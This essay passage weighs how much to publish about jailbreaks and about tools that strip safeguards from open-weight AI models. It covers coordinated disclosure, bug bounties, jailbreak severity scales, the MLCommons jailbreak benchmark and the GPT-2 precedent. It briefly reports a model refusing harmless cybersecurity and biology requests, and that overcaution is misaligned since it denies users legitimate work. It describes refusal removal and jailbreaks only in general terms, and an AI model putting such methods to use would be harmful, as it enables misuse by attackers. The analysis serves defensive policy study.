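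But neither the Financial Times nor its readers needed a tutorial for the article to make its point. Demonstrations also persuade politicians. After NCITE showed altered models to members of the House in late April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee said he was frightened by how readily available they were on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people get them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary public websites. Ogles understood that the safeguards could be removed but not how openly people were doing it, and a plain statement would have corrected him. So candour supports the lowest level of disclosure, a statement that the weakness exists, together with enough evidence to make people believe it.

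Advocates of openness can answer that it is hard to convince people a weakness is real. Software vendors spent years belittling reports that nobody outside could verify, and sceptics might doubt the Financial Times's tests because Alice, the company that worked on them, sells safety testing. The journalists could try removing the safeguards themselves because the tool was public. That is a fair reason for letting sceptics run the code, although a regulator or a newspaper could get it privately. But publishing a one-command tool to prove that novices can defeat a safeguard also, to some extent, enables them to do it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the paper that stripping out safeguards once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

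### Science

A claim that a safeguard resists removal means little unless readers know which attacks it was tested against. Suppose two laboratories each announce a more durable safeguard, and each has tested its own with an attack it wrote itself. Nobody can tell which safeguard is better, or whether either would survive a competent attacker. If both laboratories run the same published attacks, with the same settings and test questions, other researchers can compare the results, repeat them and look for mistakes.

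Research on image recognition offers a precedent for this argument. For years researchers published defences against images subtly altered to make a classifier mislabel them, and many of the defences looked strong because their inventors had tested them badly. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released a standard set of attacks and ran it against more than 50 published models. All but one proved less robust than the original papers had reported. Discovering this took working code that anyone could run on anyone else's defence, and reading the papers carefully would not have been enough.

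*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) gives similar reasons for the toolkit released by the research organisation FAR.AI: to show how fragile safeguards are, to measure how much more dangerous models become without them, to let researchers run attacks and evaluations consistently in one place, and to encourage stronger safeguards and better-informed policy. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a comparable project, a standard way to simulate many kinds of tampering, which its makers hope other researchers will refine. One of them, Rambhatla, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability". The team also found that current defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee that a model stays safe after release, so for now its benchmark mostly records failures. Such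 records may or may not lead to better safeguards, and the image attacks could be a poor guide to whether they will, because a mislabelled photograph seldom helps anyone commit a crime.

Reproducibility is a reason to publish a full description and code, the middle levels of disclosure. It is no particular reason to publish a tutorial, since anyone competent to evaluate a new safeguard can work from documented code, and it is even less of a reason to release a finished model. A one-command tool could be a convenient benchmark, but it hides settings that researchers need to see and vary.

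Code that removes a safeguard for a test will also remove it for any other purpose. Researchers could instead share such code only with people they had checked, and plenty of results in other fields stay reproducible under such terms. An advocate of openness would reply that checking favours people at known institutions, while the hobbyists and students it turns away have done much of the work on open-weight models, and that outsiders cannot refine a benchmark they cannot see. This reply is stronger where those who approve access are slow or cautious than where approval takes a day.

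Researchers also have little control over what follows publication. Andrew Arditi and his colleagues published a finding about how models refuse requests, and thousands of altered models are now based on it. When Stokel-Walker asked whether Hugging Face should host such models, Arditi answered, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

### Defensive work

Security testers regularly ask for things that models learn to refuse, because they have to write an attack to find out whether a company's network can withstand one. Wright reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests related to cybersecurity or biology. Police who want to simulate a terrorist attack could get the same refusals.

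Abliteration built its business on this frustration. In a post that Wright quotes, the company offers its model for simulated attacks, testing AI agents and red teaming (attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses), all of which it says "other models refuse to do". In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder who goes by Devon says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling how bad actors behave. GitHub makes a broader version of the same argument. It forbids content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but told the Financial Times that it allows code that people could use to develop malware because such code has "educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community".

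In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses an attack that AI agents carried out on Hugging Face earlier in 2026. He calls the attack accidental and a "clear example" of how open models make cyber defence easier. Ng is defending open weights against companies that he accuses of lobbying to hamstring their competitors. His example supports letting defenders run their own capable models, which does not always require removing the safeguards. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms find altered models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to train existing models further for their own purposes.

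A busy tester needs a working model, so this argument supports providing the finished model and the hosted service. It also supports providing a tutorial or tool to testers who must alter a model themselves, perhaps because the model is new or because a client will not let its data leave the building. It hardly requires giving anonymous strangers access to any of these.

Critics focus on that last point. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares altered models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Abliteration built its latest model on GLM-5.3, which is capable enough to make practical harm a concern. Stokel-Walker cites tests in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could develop exploits for known browser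 flaws in 12% of attempts, a rate that may still be quite useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The tests also found that, once its restrictions were removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set.

Vetting customers seems a natural compromise, but Abliteration does not require standard identity checks. According to the German technology site famesystems, this is because such checks are bad at telling legitimate use from abuse, and barriers to access would exclude smaller providers. The concern about small firms is reasonable, since a two-person consultancy may struggle to get into a programme designed for banks. The argument about identity is only partly right, because although a passport does not reveal what its holder intends, a customer who has shown one knows that investigators could find them later. Abliteration gives up most of that deterrent because in ordinary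 use it keeps neither the prompts nor the answers. It does offer a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, which will help a company that wants to control how its staff use the service, but a customer who means harm will leave it off.

### Futility

Weidmann told the Financial Times that by May 2026 people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. When the tool is this widely used, leaving the code out of a tutorial seems to achieve nothing, because a criminal will find another copy. The omission instead hurts scrupulous readers, perhaps a student whose university forbids downloading anything from an anonymous account. Hobbs made the same argument about locks, and it needs evidence for AI safeguards as much as it did for locks.

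Noam Schwartz of Alice said, "The genie is out of the bottle." Any advocate of publication could make the same point, but Schwartz concluded from it that society needs to prepare.

Alan Woodward objects to handing finished models to everyone. Those who call restraint futile can reply that this has already happened and that one more tutorial changes nothing. For a popular model and a well-known method, that may well be right. But the supply is more concentrated than the totals suggest. A handful of accounts provided most of the downloads in Sokhansanj's survey, and the man who altered Gemma 4 in 90 minutes had also written the tool. A hobbyist with forty readers can truthfully say that holding back would make no difference, but that is a much odder claim from one of the few people whose output made these models so widely available.

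The argument that withholding a method is futile also only justifies going as far as others already have. If a method is public only as a paper, there is little reason to worry about another summary of the paper, but that doesn't justify automating the method. The same limit applies to new safeguards. Several groups are trying to train models whose safeguards survive tampering, and the first person to publish a way to break one would be giving criminals information they couldn't already look up.

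## The case for reporting first and publishing in stages

A researcher who finds the first working attack on a new safeguard could tell its developer before telling the public. People who favour this want the AI field to adapt computer security's custom of coordinated disclosure. Some of them are as critical of AI companies as advocates of open publication are, and they also want findings published eventually. They disagree with those advocates about who should be told first and how much detail should be published afterwards.

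Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one to them. They are writing about closed models, so their view doesn't conflict with FAR.AI publishing its toolkit for testing safeguards on open-weight models.

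### Nowhere to send a report

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI to report a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. He used the company's address for safety problems and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, but found no place to describe a method and got no confirmation that anyone had received their report. Meta also excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting them. Researchers who test a model uninvited also take a legal risk,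 because probing for harmful answers breaks the usage policies and companies' promises not to sue often don't cover jailbreaks.

Even well-known testers have limited influence over how developers respond to their findings. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release, and he says the developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs, and don't promise to act.

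The two authors suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence, since a record of warnings could later help someone prove negligence. This is a guess, and they accept that understaffed safety teams would produce the same silence.

Researchers do have some places to report AI flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems, and several of them, including the one at CERT/CC, accept reports about any company's product. But many of the AI researchers they spoke to had never heard of the existing channels. Only three of the 12 let a reporter stay anonymous, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on four companies' models could face four different forms, with no assurance that any of the companies would tell the others. Some researchers post the jailbreak on social media instead of reporting it.

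### Secrecy agreements and self-grading

Companies that do invite reports usually ask participants to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. The company sets the reward at its discretion, using an internal rubric. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications with a similar agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI turned that programme into a permanent private one and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but kept the agreement (OpenAI, 2026).

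Some of this secrecy is justified. A working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous until the developer has blocked it, and so is the list of test questions. Even a blocked jailbreak may still work on a rival's model, or on the same model with small changes. These risks justify an embargo and a private warning to the rival, but not a permanent ban on saying that the jailbreak existed. Under the present agreements, it is unclear whether a researcher may warn the rival at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. A developer that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has an interest in keeping the testers' successes quiet and in grading them low.

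Anthropic's other disclosure rules are different. It aims to share details of serious flaws that its staff find in other people's software after 30 days, and of other flaws after 45. The May 2026 version of its ordinary bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, but for conventional security flaws Anthropic says it fully supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose" what they find once they have agreed the timing. In summer 2026 it also opened an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

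Anthropic created the cybersecurity programme just after the US government had forced Fable 5 offline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains why it is so much more open than the biological one. The difference in subject matter could also explain the gap. Defenders can patch their systems when a cybersecurity finding becomes public, but nobody can protect a population against a pathogen in a few weeks. That would justify withholding the harmful answers, but a company could still publish how many jailbreaks it had received and how long it took to fix them.

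### A clearinghouse, and a form to feed it

The two authors want developers to narrow their secrecy agreements, publish their rubrics, accept reports all year round, and exchange data on jailbreaks with one another. They would then hand much of the work to an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC.

A researcher would first complete an identity check and then submit the jailbreak. The clearinghouse's staff would grade it against a common rubric, asking outside specialists whether the model's answers were as dangerous as they looked. They would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. Afterwards the researcher could publish with credit and collect a bounty jointly funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish totals and the time each developer took to fix its models.

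Their proposal for the secrecy agreements would let researchers describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or an agreed period, but would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers confidential. The stages of publication would therefore probably end at a named method or a partial description. A runnable tutorial would go further than these two reformers are asking for, even years after the fix.

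FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, already does a small part of the clearinghouse's job. Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a working demonstration on 1 July. A reporter first answers some questions, such as whether the flaw has already hurt anyone and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the answers determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should get it, and the reporter chooses among developers, coordinators and public databases.

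One of those destinations is the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review the reports and, if one warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and integrators involved. In July, though, only a few organisations were receiving reports through the tool.

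Longpre and colleagues worried that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies by default. A clearinghouse could not do the same, because its staff would need working jailbreaks to grade them. It would also publish unflattering figures about the companies that paid its bounties. CERT/CC's independence was easier to defend because it began with government money.

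### Fable 5

In June 2026, a private report about a jailbreak led the US government to force two of the world's most capable AI models offline for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 only to its vetted partners. It warned at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, but said that no tester had found a universal one. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

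Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the Thursday evening about a report by its own researchers, who had used a series of prompts to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that at least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning.

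The two sides describe the Friday differently. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department placing both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

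David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version that weekend. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. "The ball is in Anthropic's court," Sacks wrote in his post, quoted by Tom's Hardware. The letter itself gave a broader reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed the government's own assessment of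 the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the episode a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if governments recalled models over findings like this. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

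Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and broadly agreed. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used only known vulnerabilities and ones they had planted, and that defenders need models to do this kind of work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

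Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence, with two reservations. First, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report. Second, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a determined attacker may be able to get more by the same route. Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. A technical assessment could settle that disagreement, and four members of Congress from both parties requested one in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

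Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says the classifier now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more innocent coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Under the terms listed in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to do so.

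Supporters of coordinated disclosure for AI can point to the outcome of this case. The developer knew of the flaw, repaired it within three weeks, and gave every user the repaired version at once. But nobody had agreed on a repair period beforehand, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. Project Zero's shortest deadline is seven days, while Anthropic says it had 90 minutes. Nolan cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would explain the hurry, but the report did not describe their evidence. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. It could also make researchers hesitate to report findings to officials if they expected a disproportionate response.

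### Two scales for severity

Within three weeks of the shutdown, CNAS and Anthropic had each proposed a way to grade jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for receiving each new jailbreak, reproducing it, testing it on other companies' models, grading it, and deciding when it can be made public. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and intends developers and governments to use it when they talk to each other.

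| What the graders judge | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the help obtained | **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | **Unlocks:** from minor or already available help to severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| Range of requests affected | **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | **Universality:** one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
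| Effort needed to use it | **Ease of weaponization:** the work and skill needed to turn a known technique into an attack | No separate axis |
| Kind of interaction | No separate axis | **Depth:** a single exchange, a longer conversation, or extended work by an AI agent |
| Availability of the technique | **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain it | **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

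CNAS gives no numbers, but in its draft Anthropic adds up the scores on the four axes and converts the total into one of five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the calculated level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

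A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell would have scored as severe because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output would score nothing today.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes the draft but objects that AI companies would maintain the scale that grades their own products. It would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit for software security, take over the scale. The writer is a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project, so he has a stake in who runs the scale, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave make much the same complaint about self-grading. The article also draws a warning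 from CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Organisations spent years patching in order of that score, although it took no account of whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine mattered. A jailbreak of a shop's chatbot and a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers could likewise get the same score.

### A tutorial on Anthropic's scale

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a closed model write attack code that no public tool can produce. The technique works against several kinds of target, but it takes skilled prompting and many attempts. She tells only the developer. The technique scores above zero for capability gain and breadth, and low for ease. It scores zero for discoverability because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

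If she then publishes a description, discoverability rises to its maximum because anyone can obtain the technique. If she turns the description into a runnable tutorial, with code that handles the prompting and the repeated attempts, ease of weaponization probably rises too. Publishing has then raised two of the four scores, even though the model is no more capable than before. Whether the total reaches a higher level depends on where it started. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which Anthropic rates CJS-4, at the high end of the scale.

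Now suppose she waits until the developer has blocked the technique and it works on no other model. The technique then gives an attacker nothing, so the capability gain is zero and the tutorial rates CJS-0, however many people read it. On this scale, that is the argument for reporting first. But a tutorial on an unreported technique also rates CJS-0 if the model's answers add nothing to what ordinary tools supply. Mitchell mentions one such case, a harmless example of a common database attack drawn from widely available tutorials.

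Anthropic wrote the scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks of a model that it hosts, so it applies to safeguard removal only by a loose analogy. If altered copies of an open-weight model are already on Hugging Face, they count as tools attackers already have, and another tutorial on altering that model scores zero. Any later tutorials would also score zero, even if together they taught thousands of people a method that would work on next month's model. Capability gain also depends on whether the output would help an expert, "and not only novices", while the worry about runnable tutorials is largely about novices. An author would therefore learn less from a low score than it might seem. CNAS's diffusion axis fits tutorials somewhat better, because it treats an openly published technique and an openly published prompt as different degrees of spread.

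### What MLCommons published and held back

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that produces standard tests for AI, had to decide how much to publish about jailbreaks that work on models nobody can withdraw after release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The rewriting raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The test did not cover attacks that alter a model's weights, but MLCommons faced the same problem as a tutorial writer, because it had working attacks, a scientific reason to share them, and no prospect of a general fix.

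They published each model's overall grade and how far its safety fell under attack. They published results for each type of harm and each category of attack only as averages across all eight models. They also published the classification of jailbreak techniques, the scoring rules and the measured error rates of the automated graders. They withheld which particular attacks they used, the rewritten prompts, the reusable templates, the code and the exact set-up of the graders. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect this material under controlled conditions. By October the attack code had received a real check, though from one of the consortium's own member organisations rather than an outside reviewer.

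Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result, so they judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. For each subject they considered, among other things, how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers were short of information or of materials. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. Child sexual abuse seemed to call for the same treatment, but child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help the organisations that fight it. Maple and colleagues expect to publish those results once they can attach reliable margins of error.

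MLCommons had a second reason for secrecy, since developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them safer. The benchmark is therefore an imperfect guide for tutorials, which don't lose their value when developers read them. It also differs from coordinated disclosure in an important way, because MLCommons set no date for releasing the attack code, and with these eight models it is hard to see what event would make the code safe to release.

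### Whom to tell about released weights

An author who has written a tutorial on removing an open-weight model's safeguards and wants to report first must decide whom to tell. The developer is the obvious choice and can use the information in its next release. But Hugging Face hosts the files, other companies run the model as a service or have built it into products, and an unknown number of people keep private copies. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University, who advised the FLARE-AI team, points out that someone who finds a problem in one system is not looking across all the vendors and integrators that may share it.

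A coordinator such as CERT/CC could reach many of these companies, and some of them could act on the report. A firm that offers the model to its customers can add a filter or switch to another model. If the method also defeats a safeguard in an unreleased model, a private report could matter a great deal, because the developer can still change the weights or delay their release. None of the recipients can alter the copies that people have already downloaded. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread when people adapt one model to make another, so even the best current tool for routing reports was not designed for this case.

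Timing is just as awkward, because without a patch to wait for, the author has to choose an arbitrary deadline, and a developer that dislikes the publicity can always ask for more time. CNAS's proposal would let government agencies, rather than the author, decide when a jailbreak becomes public, but in the Fable 5 case government officials were a party to the dispute over severity.

Participation is also incomplete. Longpre and colleagues consulted mainly North American and European organisations. The developers they consulted were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They did not consult Z.ai, whose model the startup Abliteration altered.

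## The case for withholding runnable instructions

An author with nobody useful to report to can still decide how much to publish. Some people want the public to know how weak these safeguards are but see no need to hand out the means of removing them. They want authors to publish the finding, the measurements and perhaps a general account of the cause, but keep the code and working settings private. Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether a release only records a weakness or also makes it much cheaper and easier to exploit.

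### Ideas, data and attention

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a weapon's blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially effective option, even one already in print, because this shortens a malicious person's long search among possible methods.

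The idea that people can remove refusals from open-weight models has been public for years, so repeating it adds little risk. Code with working settings is more specific, because it gives people the data to do it. A popular course that recommends one method out of dozens also creates an attention hazard by directing people to that method, even if all its code was already on GitHub. Authors who say they have only collected public material tend to overlook this hazard.

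Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so large, and he did not derive a policy of secrecy from his categories. He also warned that clumsy suppression backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. That is a reason to avoid noisy attempts to remove well-known tutorials. It is a much weaker reason to include a code file in a new one, although announcing the omission may tempt somebody to supply the missing code.

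Biologists have tried to separate findings from methods in the same way. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. According to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), the board advised in December that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments, while the government arranged access for scientists with a legitimate need. Paul Keim, who chaired the panel, expected the details to get out eventually and hoped that work on vaccines and drugs would get a head start. The advice was not binding, and the board changed it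 in March 2012. NSABB (2012) recommended publishing revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, saying that the revised data did not appear to enable immediate misuse.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for withholding starts where Maple and colleagues did, from the fact that nobody can take back a publication. An author who withholds code today can still release it next year, which favours waiting when nobody knows how dangerous the code is. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But waiting only helps if the code is not already public, the delay does little harm, and the author is likely to learn something in the meantime. Those conditions may hold for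 the first attack on a new safeguard, but they are unlikely to hold for another notebook on a method from 2024.

The second assumption is that a tutorial mainly serves people who lack skill. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) plots the effect of a publication against the reader's ability. The effect is greatest in the middle, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", because people with very little ability cannot use the publication and people as able as its author would probably have worked it out for themselves. Code that is easy to run extends this zone to people with hardly any expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore object to judging a publication by what the most capable attackers already know, since those attackers are only part of the population. Lewis and colleagues add that scientists can share easily discovered facts quite freely when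 the main worry is a few sophisticated enemies, who will have them anyway. When the worry is a large number of unsophisticated people, having to discover even an easy fact may be enough to stop most of them.

This argument is a good answer to Hobbs, whose rogues were professionals. But it also requires that unskilled people with bad intentions have no easier route, and many do, because they can download a model with its safeguards already removed. For popular models, this is the weakest point in the case for withholding. Withholding the code would also slow down honest beginners.

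One argument for withholding instructions is that a tutorial can stay useful after people stop using the model in its examples, so in the long run it could do more harm than an altered copy of that model. This is true only if the method keeps working as models grow and developers change how they train refusals. Weidmann's 90 minutes of work on Gemma 4 suggest that methods do carry over to newer models. Results on the largest models are less certain, and removing refusals can damage a model's performance. If developers found a very different way to build in refusals, most existing tutorials would be obsolete.

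Finally, the worst uses have to be grave enough to outweigh many small benefits. Suppose a tutorial saves each of 10,000 honest readers a day's work, or about 40 working years in total, but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million additional deaths. The expected loss is one life, against one working lifetime saved, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to publish. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is a hundred lives and the case for withholding is overwhelming. If it is one in a billion, publishing is clearly right. Nobody can measure chances this small, so people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions by guessing differently. The premise also holds only if the model knows enough to help with a catastrophe. For spam or petty fraud, where the worst case is much milder, the small benefits may well outweigh the harm.

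### A stripped model on a private computer

Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, made a more concrete version of this argument in July 2026. Some researchers doubt that AI will transform terrorism, because terrorists have historically preferred tools that are accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because a capable model running without safeguards on the user's own hardware has all of these qualities. The user also needs no account, no company logs the questions, and no provider can withdraw access. In his organisation's pilot tests, two models with their safeguards removed complied with nearly every request.

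Hadley's description fits a small model on a laptop better than the most capable models. He mentions an open-weight model of 2.8 trillion parameters, far too large for home hardware, and argues that its size will no longer offer protection once somebody hosts a version without safeguards. That is plausible, but people using a hosted service would lose much of the privacy that made such a model attractive. He also concedes that terrorist organisations are probably no quicker than anyone else to adopt new technology. He worries more about individuals who radicalise themselves online, for whom a little help and encouragement could add up over a long conversation.

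Hadley does not want to ban open models, which he regards as one of the most valuable developments in the field because they give organisations privacy and control and let countries without a leading laboratory run capable systems under their own law. He asks developers to try removing their own safeguards before a release and to publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or none, may be proportionate. He also wants companies that run models without safeguards at scale to check their customers. He does not address these proposals to tutorial writers, and his tests would make more information about weak safeguards public. Someone who favours withholding code can still support the tests, because a developer can report that its safeguard failed without publishing the script that defeated it.

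Hadley says he knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. OpenAI has come close. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before deciding whether to release it in 2025. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Its test measured how much harm an altered model could do rather than how hard the model was to alter, and hundreds of altered versions have appeared since. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

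### GPT-2

AI researchers first argued in earnest about withholding in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The announcement did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though people remember GPT-2 that way. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion.

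Over the next nine months OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion, and gave selected partners early access to the larger ones. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases of their own. Two master's students at Brown University published their replica to show that a malicious actor could easily build the model and that withholding it was futile. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but nobody had found any doing so.

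Many of the researchers who published similar models borrowed their reasons from computer security. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a fake news generator, argued that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he released his own team's model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe think borrowing these reasons was a mistake. A software company can often patch a flaw in weeks, but there is no similar fix for the public's habit of trusting a fluent article or a familiar voice on the telephone.

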